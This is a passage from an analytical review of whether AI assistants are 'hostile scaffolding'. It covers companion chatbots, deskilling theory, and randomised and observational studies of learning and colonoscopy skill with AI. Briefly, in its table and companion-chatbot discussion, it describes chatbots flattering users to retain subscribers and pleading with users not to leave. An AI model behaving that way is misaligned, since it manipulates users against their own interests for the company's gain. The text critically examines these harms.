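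The machines also mislead players about the odds. On early mechanical machines, people could watch the reels and estimate their chances fairly well. On later machines, a random number generator picks the result and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, including one jackpot symbol. The chance of a jackpot appears to be 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000. But if the generator picks from 64 hidden positions for each reel, and only one corresponds to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 64 × 64 × 64, or 1 in 262,144, about 33 times lower. If the designers assign many of the hidden positions to the blanks beside the jackpot symbol, the reels will also often stop one step short of a win, which encourages people to keep playing. The 1984 patent for this method stressed the importance of a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it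 really offers.

### Why Sterelny doubts that this matters much

Sterelny accepts that people manipulate one another's information, but expects it mainly in one-on-one dealings with high stakes, as when somebody doctors Otto's notebook. Sharing a resource makes it safer, because a crook who wanted to misdirect one passenger with a false underground map would have to change the maps in the stations, in the carriages and in print, which would hardly be worth the effort. Sterelny's other example is a Monty Python sketch about a phrasebook that makes Hungarian visitors say absurd things in English. The sketch is funny partly because whoever wrote such a book could never know who would read it, or where, and so would have little to gain.

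Timms and Spurrett accept both examples but deny that they cover every case. A casino profits from anyone who walks in, so it doesn't need to single out a victim. It controls the whole room and can respond to what each player does, whereas the phrasebook's author never meets the readers. Phones now give companies similar control without a building. On this view, hostile scaffolding is profitable whenever placing it around enough people costs less than it brings in, and cheap computing has lowered that cost.

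Chatbots lack some of the protection that Sterelny describes. Passengers at a station all look at the same map, so any of them might notice a mistake. Two nurses who ask a chatbot about the same problem may get different answers, and neither sees the other's. But they can put the question to a rival company's chatbot, and researchers can ask thousands of questions to look for a consistent slant. A slanted chatbot is therefore harder to expose than a false map, but easier to expose than a doctored notebook.

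### Who gains from a chatbot

To apply the definition to a chatbot, one has to name a task, a user whose interests suffer and a beneficiary who influences the design. The nurse could meet quite different cases in a single week:

| Case | Her task | Does she lose? | Who gains? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts a clear and correct letter | Informing a doctor | No | The company, by helping her | No |
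| It gives her a wrong dose | Checking a medicine | Yes | Nobody | No, though it is dangerous |
| Her employer sets it to fill every spare minute with visits | Deciding how long to stay with a patient | Yes, if patients need longer | The employer, who chose the settings | Probably |
| The company designs it to flatter her so that she keeps subscribing | Judging how she handled a row with her son | Yes | The company | Yes |
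| It flatters her because earlier users rewarded flattery, though nobody at the company wanted this | The same | Yes | The company, if she stays longer | Yes, on the wording of the definition |

The last case is the most contentious because "hostile" suggests an intent to harm, which Timms and Spurrett's definition doesn't mention. They build their argument partly on the cuckoo, whose chick makes begging calls that get a reed warbler to bring it extra food. The chick doesn't plan this; natural selection favoured calls that worked. A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot retains the most users could arrive at a hostile design in a similar way. Its users would be no better off than if the company had set out to deceive them, though the company may deserve less blame.

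A company's business model also affects how much it gains from prolonged use. A casino earns more from each extra minute of play. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing behind every answer, so its heaviest users can cost it money. It mainly wants subscribers not to cancel. Selling advertising would bring its interests closer to the casino's, since longer conversations leave room for more adverts. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies manipulative chatbot designs. Its categories include outputs that steer people towards prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction, outputs that distort what users believe, and outputs that push them towards particular choices. Researchers can use the classification to decide what to look for, but it doesn't show how common these designs are.

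### The argument about chatbot friends

*LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne, 2026) argues that chatbots are hostile scaffolds when people treat them as friends. It says that users tend to become addictively dependent, risk losing social and moral skills, and are likely to lose motivation to deal with other people. The company that helped establish and refine the product benefits, profiting from widespread loneliness.

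The claim about the beneficiary is easier to accept for Replika, an app sold as a companion, than for a general assistant. In *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, de Wynter studied conversations with ChatGPT that went beyond its marketed use as a task assistant. In 37% of the dialogues classed as lonely, users sought advice or validation. De Wynter considers this riskier than using a purpose-built system because ChatGPT wasn't designed for it. Any harm might then come from the company's negligence rather than from hostility.

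Whether users are worse off depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025) asked people when they turned to chatbots for companionship or support, and the usual answer was "When I'm alone", often late at night. A conversation at two in the morning may replace only lying awake. But someone might be alone that evening because talking to a chatbot was easier than arranging to see a friend. The nurse's lapsed weekly call could be an example.

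The available evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. Scientific American describes research by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who read nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 about the companion app Replika. Many users said it helped them with mental-health problems or made them feel less alone, and several thought it better than their real friends because it listened without judging. Laestadius saw an "incredible risk of dependency" in validation that is available 24 hours a day. But people who post about an app are unlikely to be typical users, and Replika was a much simpler program then. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) finds some evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness and improve mood in the short term, but also reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. An article in Psychiatric Times (2026) suggests that companion apps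 can give people with social anxiety or autism a safe place to practise conversation, but do harm when they replace real relationships.

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne therefore have a good case against a companion app that its maker tunes to keep people talking, at least for users who had other people to turn to. The evidence doesn't support extending that case to chatbot friends in general. Their argument is also harder to make because it appeals to users' overall interests. The gambling example suggests a simpler one. Like a gambler, someone chatting at midnight has to decide when to stop. A companion that responds to "goodnight" with a plea to stay interferes with that decision to the company's advantage, even if it relieves loneliness.

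Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, objects on different grounds. Friends care about each other for the other's own sake, and Helton argues that a language model can neither give nor receive such care. Helton concludes that a relationship that mimics friendship in a certain way is bad in itself. If that is right, a free companion from a charity would be bad in itself too, even if studies showed that it reduced loneliness. But something bad in itself can still be worth having on balance, as a painful operation is, so Helton's argument doesn't settle whether a very lonely person should delete a companion app.

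### Harm without a villain

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Ferdman describes "capacity-hostile" environments, which give people too few occasions to develop and use core human capacities such as reasoning, forming caring and moral relationships, creating, and persisting at something difficult. An environment can be bad in this way even if no one benefits from it. Ferdman holds that using these capacities well is part of what makes a life good, a view called developmental perfectionism. For example, someone who reaches the top of Everest by helicopter gets the view but misses most of what makes climbing it worthwhile.

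Ferdman argues that people develop these capacities much as they develop skills. They need to start and adjust actions themselves rather than respond to cues, and they need slow practice in which they make mistakes. They also need other people, preferably in person, to show them how to do the thing and why it is worth doing.

Personal assistants might remove all three. Forming a plan means settling on one option and coordinating it with other plans and people. If the nurse asks how to make peace with her son and carries out the suggestions, she has followed a plan she didn't form. If the plan fails, she can blame the assistant, so she may learn less from the failure.

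Ferdman does not object to an assistant that organises someone's day, provided that the person exercises the relevant capacities elsewhere. Ferdman worries that a single assistant may become secretary, adviser and companion at once. It is always available and, unlike a good mentor, doesn't withdraw once the learner is ready. Ferdman thinks it unrealistic to expect users to be "virtuous superheroes" who resist relying on it through willpower, and so puts the responsibility on design. Assistants could limit the length of conversations, make unexpected suggestions and direct users to other people.

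The line between forming a plan and following one is less clear than the argument requires. Ferdman's example is Sunsama, an app that asks users each morning to rank their tasks and connect them to their goals for the week, then fits the tasks into a calendar. The user still decides what matters, and the app coordinates the tasks. People also follow plans made by physiotherapists and spouses without becoming less capable. Ferdman would presumably answer that such helpers plan only a small part of a person's life, but doesn't say how much is too much. Anyone who thinks a good life is whatever satisfies the person living it will reject the argument from the start.

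### Which skills are worth keeping

People have lost skills to technology many times. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, cites archers displaced by gunpowder and scribes replaced by the printing press. Some predicted losses mostly didn't happen. According to Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes*, critics warned that calculators would destroy arithmetic, but studies generally found that students with sustained access to calculators used a wider range of problem-solving methods.

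Most sailors who have GPS lose little by not knowing how to navigate by the stars, and Ferdman lists navigating among the skills that people can sometimes lose without harm. But a society may still need a few people, such as naval officers, who can navigate by the stars. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching the skill in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

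Sharma and colleagues are right to set star navigation apart from the abilities to perceive, judge and act, because people use those abilities to supervise their tools. A sailor who can't read the stars can still notice that the GPS shows the boat in the middle of a field, but someone who can no longer weigh evidence can't check an assistant's reasoning in a comparable way, because checking it means weighing evidence. They also can't easily judge whether they rely on the assistant too much.

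A single task often uses both kinds of skill. Ferdman includes writing among the skills that it is sometimes acceptable to lose. But when the nurse writes to a doctor about a confused patient, she has to decide which of a dozen observations matter. She still makes that judgement if the assistant only tidies her sentences, but if it turns a recording of the visit into a finished letter, she may stop judging what matters without noticing, because the letters look as good as before.

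In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) think that this separates generative AI from earlier tools. A calculator supports one function, whereas an AI system can produce the explanation, weigh the evidence and recommend what to do. They see little danger in lost skill as such, since people have always reorganised their thinking around new supports. They worry instead about "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over evaluation without deciding what they will remain responsible for. On this account, the nurse could safely give up drafting if she still chose the main points before seeing a draft.

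### Judging a change by the values it changed

Suppose that after a year with the assistant, the nurse tells a researcher she doesn't miss writing letters and that the calls with her old colleague were never very important. Before she had the assistant, she would have said both mattered a great deal. The change did no harm if the researcher judges it by the nurse's present values, but by her earlier values she has lost two things she cared about.

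Ferdman gives a reason to distrust the later answer. People learn what a capacity is worth partly by practising it, so those who stop early never appreciate its higher levels. They then have little reason to start again, and if enough people stop early, few are left to teach others. Timms and Spurrett judge addiction from the earlier standpoint. Someone who is not addicted to gambling has no interest in becoming addicted, however much they might want to keep playing once addicted.

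Earlier values can't always take priority, though. A girl who hates violin lessons at nine may be glad of them at thirty, and it would be odd to call them a failure because she once wanted to quit. The nurse's old attachment to her letters might have been little more than pride in a chore.

One solution is to use a standard that doesn't depend on what the nurse wants at either time, such as Ferdman's list of capacities. That requires defending the list to people who reject it, possibly including her. Another is to ask how her values changed: whether she understood what was happening, whether she could have gone back, and whether anyone profited from steering her. This works well for the gambling machine, which misleads players about their chances, but less well for the nurse, who understood each small step and never considered all of them together.

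The difficulty also limits what users can tell researchers. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* is right that the nurse knows things about her use of the assistant that no company could find out without asking her. She can report that it calms her or that she has stopped calling a friend. But the assistant may have shaped her view of whether the trade was worthwhile. A company that trains its models on users' approval has the same problem, because its earlier products may have changed what users approve of. Researchers have tried to model these changing preferences mathematically, but they still have to decide whose preferences count.

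A researcher could at least question the nurse three times: before she gets the assistant, when she could write down what she hopes to keep, a year later, and after a month without it. If she preferred life with the assistant every time, it would be hard to argue that the assistant had harmed her by changing her values. If her answers conflicted, the researcher would know which values had changed, but would still have to argue about which to trust. A child who has had an assistant since before she could write would have no earlier answers to compare with her later ones.

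## Experiments on skill, learning and persistence

To find out whether AI leaves people less capable, experimenters usually randomly assign people to practise the same task with or without AI, then test everyone without it. They need the final test because the AI group's practice scores show only what people can produce with the tool. A student who copies every answer from a chatbot can get full marks in practice without learning anything.

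The practice scores measure what people can produce with the tool, so a student who copies every answer from a chatbot can get full marks in practice without learning anything. The test scores measure what people can do alone.

Because tests use different scales, researchers often convert the gap between the groups into an effect size:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

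The standard deviation (SD) measures how far individual scores spread around the average. In one experiment described below, people who had practised with AI solved 57% of the test problems and the others solved 74%. Dividing the difference of −17 points by the SD of about 38 points gives an effect of −0.45. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average member of the AI group did better than only about a third of the other group. Most effects in education are smaller. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 randomised trials in which the median effect was 0.10.

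### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor used the same underlying model but gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. A third group practised without AI.

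Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, when nobody had AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its users did no better than students who had practised without AI.

The practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look like a great success. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

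The trial covered one subject at one school, and two features may have made the harm more likely. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) point out in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the chatbots already contained the practice problems, so students could get answers with almost no effort. The exam also took place in the same 90-minute session, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later.

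### Engineers learning an unfamiliar tool

Adults often have to learn something new while doing a task at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recreated this situation with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

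Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the research, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points. The effect size was −0.74. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes.

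The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Programmers also need this skill to check code that an AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
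|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

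The first three groups did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. But the programmers who used AI chose their own approach, so the result doesn't show that anyone who asks for explanations will do as well. People who ask follow-up questions may learn quickly anyway, and the 86% is the average of only two of them.

### Giving up sooner

In the trials described so far, people were learning something new. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) instead used tasks that most adults first met at school. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Some participants could use a chatbot that had access to the answers, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve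 alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, with and without earlier AI | Effect | Skipped, with and without earlier AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% and 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% | +0.27 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% and 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% | +0.42 |

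The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. People who couldn't do fractions stayed in the AI group because the chatbot had solved the problems for them. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available. The effect on correct answers fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

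No experiment randomly gave some people a chatbot that offered only hints, but in the second one, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used theirs. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, who had worked alone and solved 77%. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the chatbot at all, and they solved 89%. They had also practised without help, so the most likely explanation for their higher score is that people who ignore an available source of answers are unusually able or determined, even though the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start. The difference between those who wanted answers and those who wanted hints could have a similar cause.

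Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up. A chatbot that finishes a problem in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. And people who never struggle through a problem don't discover that they could have solved it. A less worrying possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the chatbot halfway through a badly paid task. In the second experiment the control group also lost a panel of worked examples, but they had already seen those examples, so this was a much smaller loss than losing a chatbot that could do all the work.

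### The essay study and its critics

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely publicised study from the MIT Media Lab, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing and more trouble recalling their own arguments afterwards.

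Critics have questioned the study's sample size and its analysis of the recordings, and Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke compares the study with the Trio experiment and complains that people treat each new paper of this kind as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

People would be expected to show lower brain activity when a chatbot does some of their writing, so even a perfect recording of that activity wouldn't show lasting damage. To look for an effect that persists without the tool, Kosmyna and colleagues brought participants back for a fourth session and had the ChatGPT users write without it. Only 18 people took part, split between two groups. The memory finding is more believable but less surprising, since people tend to remember sentences they composed better than sentences they were given.

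### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes ran a similar experiment with 211 students at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, and got the opposite result. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. That half scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. They were still 0.21 SD ahead on a surprise test a week later, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference.

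Some students broke the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the first effect from 0.28 to 0.15. But nobody broke the rules in the second session, and the essays students wrote then, also without AI, were better too.

Both groups spent almost the same time on the assignment, but students with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Their most common request to ChatGPT was to explain a concept. This may explain much of the difference from the Turkish trial, since a student who copies the answer to a maths problem skips the part of the exercise that teaches the maths, while one who gets help with an essay on carbon capture can use the time saved to learn about the subject.

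Contractor and Reyes classed 9% of AI users, probably six or seven people, as pure "automation" users, who had ChatGPT do the work. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the whole advantage was gone when they wrote on their own a week later. Students who had used ChatGPT mainly as a tutor kept most of their lead on the test.

Students overestimated how much AI would help them. Those who had worked without it guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by about 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 4 points.

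Other randomised trials also found gains. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. It found that the gains from AI and human tutors were equivalent to within 0.25 standard deviations, a margin wide enough to include differences that a school would care about.

Autor registered a trial of a specialised tool that drafts and criticises patent claims (*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*). According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better work later, when they no longer had it, but junior lawyers did not. The seniors may have known enough to learn from good suggestions and reject bad ones. But Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which adults with less education kept some of their gains after losing the AI, so expertise can't be the whole explanation.

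Contractor and Reyes calculate an average effect of +0.19 SD across 14 other experiments on AI and learning. Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average doesn't measure what happens when people use a chatbot however they like.

### Building a tutor that holds back

If copying answers causes the harm, the obvious remedy is a chatbot that doesn't give them. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which learners had the same AI tool, but some were randomly steered towards using it as a tutor. In four of the experiments, those learners later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher than learners who used the tool as they liked. GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base was 0.18 standard deviations.

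Two remedies failed. A tutor designed to guide students gradually did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. Students who received written advice on how to use AI well pasted in fewer questions but did no better on the exam. Companies and schools could easily rely too much on advice, because it is the cheapest remedy and they can offer it without changing anything else.

Giving students answers may do harm even without AI. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), a physics homework trial, found no significant overall effect from either AI-generated hints or a workbook's answers and explanations. The weakest third of students gained 0.67 SD from the AI hints. The middle third lost 0.54 SD from the workbook answers but lost nothing from the hints. These figures are rough because each third contained few students.

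Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed 89 statistics students for seven weeks. All of them had an AI agent, so the trial can't show whether having AI was better than not having it. In the first group, the agent quizzed students and adjusted its questions to their earlier answers. In the second group, it asked a fixed list of questions and gave no feedback. In the third, students asked it whatever they liked. The groups' average final test scores were 78, 75 and 67 out of 100, respectively. The first group clearly outscored the third, but the other differences could have been due to chance.

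Having to recall the material may matter more here than how sophisticated the agent was. Psychologists established long before chatbots that people remember more when they test themselves at intervals than when they reread. The fixed list, which could have been printed on paper, came close to the adaptive version. Judging by their conversation logs, the students who could ask whatever they liked also put in less effort, averaging 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.85 and 0.74 in the two groups that the agent quizzed.

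### Results over a term or longer

The largest trial lasted whole academic terms and had positive results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 55 classes and about 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers asked instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, then randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or wait a term. The instructors made practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

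Students in classes with the new tools improved by 0.32 SD relative to the others on exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be small or very large. The students with the tools didn't attend or participate measurably more, or rate their courses higher.

The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the work instructors put into it. An instructor who spends weeks thinking about where students get stuck may well teach better, with or without a chatbot. Li and colleagues also can't say which designs worked. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, in which case the trial compared well-designed AI with whatever students already did, rather than with no AI.

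In a non-randomised study, Strömberg and colleagues examined how students use AI without any designed intervention. They combined 30 months of school records with a June 2025 survey that asked 26,811 students in one Chinese county when they had started using AI. They then compared the change in each user's results with the change among students who never started. After six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and university fell by 24% and 18%, and those losses took about two years to appear in full.

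These numbers are hard to believe at face value. The fall in monthly scores is 1.4 SD, enough to take an average student down to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects shrinks the standard deviation, and that the usual measure would roughly halve the effect, which would still take an average student down to about the 24th percentile. Part of the drop may come from teenagers who started using AI because they were losing interest in school, and whose marks would have fallen anyway. By the end of the period about 80% of students used AI, so those who never started were an unusual comparison group.

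The pattern within the results is more convincing than their size. About four-fifths of the AI users finished homework faster than the quickest students without AI, and this group accounts for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), also not randomised, used records from a commercial maths platform and found that after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI can solve, and later did worse on them under supervision.

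The losses among Chinese students also shrank over time. Five months of AI use was associated with a fall in exam scores of about 25% in early 2023 and 16% by mid-2025. Students or teachers may have been adapting, as Laland and Brown would expect, but the later users may also have been a different kind of student from the earlier ones.

### Lost skill, missed practice or less effort

People may score poorly after AI access is removed because they lost a skill, never acquired it, or didn't try very hard during the test, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

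The results from the Turkish school and the Trio experiment are early signs of never-skilling. The students and programmers who let the AI do the work learned less of the new material. The amounts of learning were small, and most of the programmers could probably have caught up by spending another afternoon with Trio, but never-skilling becomes serious if nobody ever makes them do so.

People who learn less than others can also still be improving. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order from a list of clues. For twenty minutes, some could give up a small number of points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. On the final puzzles, which everyone did without help, every group was faster than at the start. Correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 among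 people who never had access to help, by 1.66 where help required more points and by 1.32 where it required fewer. Even the largest difference between groups could plausibly be due to chance. People who worked longer on each puzzle before asking for help improved more, but they chose how long to wait, so waiting may not have caused the improvement.

Liu and colleagues' results look more like a drop in effort, combined with less practice, than a loss of skill, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions after a chatbot solves eleven problems for them. The people working alone had just practised on similar problems, while many in the AI group had only typed requests. Pay may matter as well. Liu and colleagues told participants they would be paid the same however many problems they solved. Wu and colleagues paid for each correct solution, and their groups ended up equally accurate, although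 people who had earlier had cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had had none. The tasks differed too, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would be to repeat the fractions experiment and offer half the participants a dollar for each correct answer. If the payment closed the gap between the AI group and the people working alone, that would show the problem was motivation.

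None of the randomised trials covered here shows deskilling, the loss of an established skill. The evidence for deskilling comes mostly from observational studies of professionals, such as doctors who examine the bowel with AI assistance.

Short trials don't show how repeated AI use affects people over the long run. If the drop in effort wears off overnight, a thousand sessions might leave a person no worse off than one. Liu and colleagues fear that the drop builds up, because each use of AI makes unaided work feel harder and the next use more tempting. That is plausible, and the slow growth of the losses in China fits it, but a fifteen-minute experiment can't test it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many earlier studies, found no significant difference between short and long periods of use. This is weak evidence against a build-up, since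 students rarely use a course tool for long enough to lose an established skill.

A proper trial would start with people who are already skilled. Researchers could recruit several hundred nurses who write their own letters, give half of them an AI assistant and ask everyone to write a letter unaided every few months. They couldn't test too often, because each test would also be practice. It would be harder to keep the other half away from AI for a year. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings and tasks that took less than an afternoon.

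## Studies of people at work before and after automation

To find out whether automation makes skilled people lose their skills, researchers mostly have to study workplaces that adopted it for their own reasons, where researchers can't control what else changes. A hospital that buys new software may also start seeing different patients, and its staff gain experience whatever software they use.

Such studies are also hard to run because employers seldom switch off a tool they have paid for. The most useful evidence comes from unusual cases, such as clinics that turned the tool off on certain days for a trial, a company that cancelled its software, and a support desk whose system sometimes failed.

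### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with a higher rate are less likely to get bowel cancer later. Several companies sell AI tools that mark possible growths on the video during the examination. These tools recognise images and are not chatbots, but they offer a rare chance to see what happens to experts who get help with a difficult judgement.

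*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI colonoscopy tool in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

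The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

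Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the result. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and found cancer in eight patients compared with six earlier. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change, but the drop seems to have come mainly from less serious growths.

### Other explanations for the drop

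Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The doctors may have been seeing a different kind of patient, though they weren't necessarily busier, since they had stopped doing screening examinations. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing for 37% of patients. They also couldn't check whether doctors had started to hurry, because they had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, when doctors do most of their looking.

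The results from days with AI are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, three percentage points less than before they had any AI. In randomised trials, similar tools have raised the rate by about eight points on average. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, they should have done at least as well with the tool as they did before they had it. The drop could be chance, but it also fits the possibility that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

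Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that earlier trials made AI look better than it is because the doctors in the comparison group also used AI at other times and had become worse without it. On this view, the tool partly makes up for a decline that it caused. Both interpretations fit the data, and a clinic that never received the tool would have helped to decide between them. If that clinic's rate had also fallen in early 2022, the tool could hardly have been the cause.

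The drop was also uneven. The average rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they started highest. People who score unusually well in one period tend to score closer to average in the next, even when their ability hasn't changed. That may explain why the highest rates fell most, but not why the overall rate fell.

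If the tool did cause the drop, lost knowledge is an unlikely reason, because a doctor with 28 years' experience would probably not forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors may come to rely on the tool and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less while AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the tool's mark might search less actively when the tool is off. This would resemble the drop in effort that Liu and colleagues found with fractions, and it should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

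### Later studies of the same skill

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. Other studies of colonoscopy have not repeated its result.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) that was 5 millimetres or larger. The Polish and Norwegian percentages therefore measure different things, and only the changes along each row are comparable.

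| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | Without it, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians did better with the tool and seem to have kept about half of the gain. But the three who had found polyps least often at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination, the improvement almost disappeared. They concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

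The results may differ partly because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors might have faded if they had stopped using AI, but nobody measured them after a long break from it.

The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the tool. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and people are unlikely to come to depend on a tool they try to ignore. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so they would have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones.

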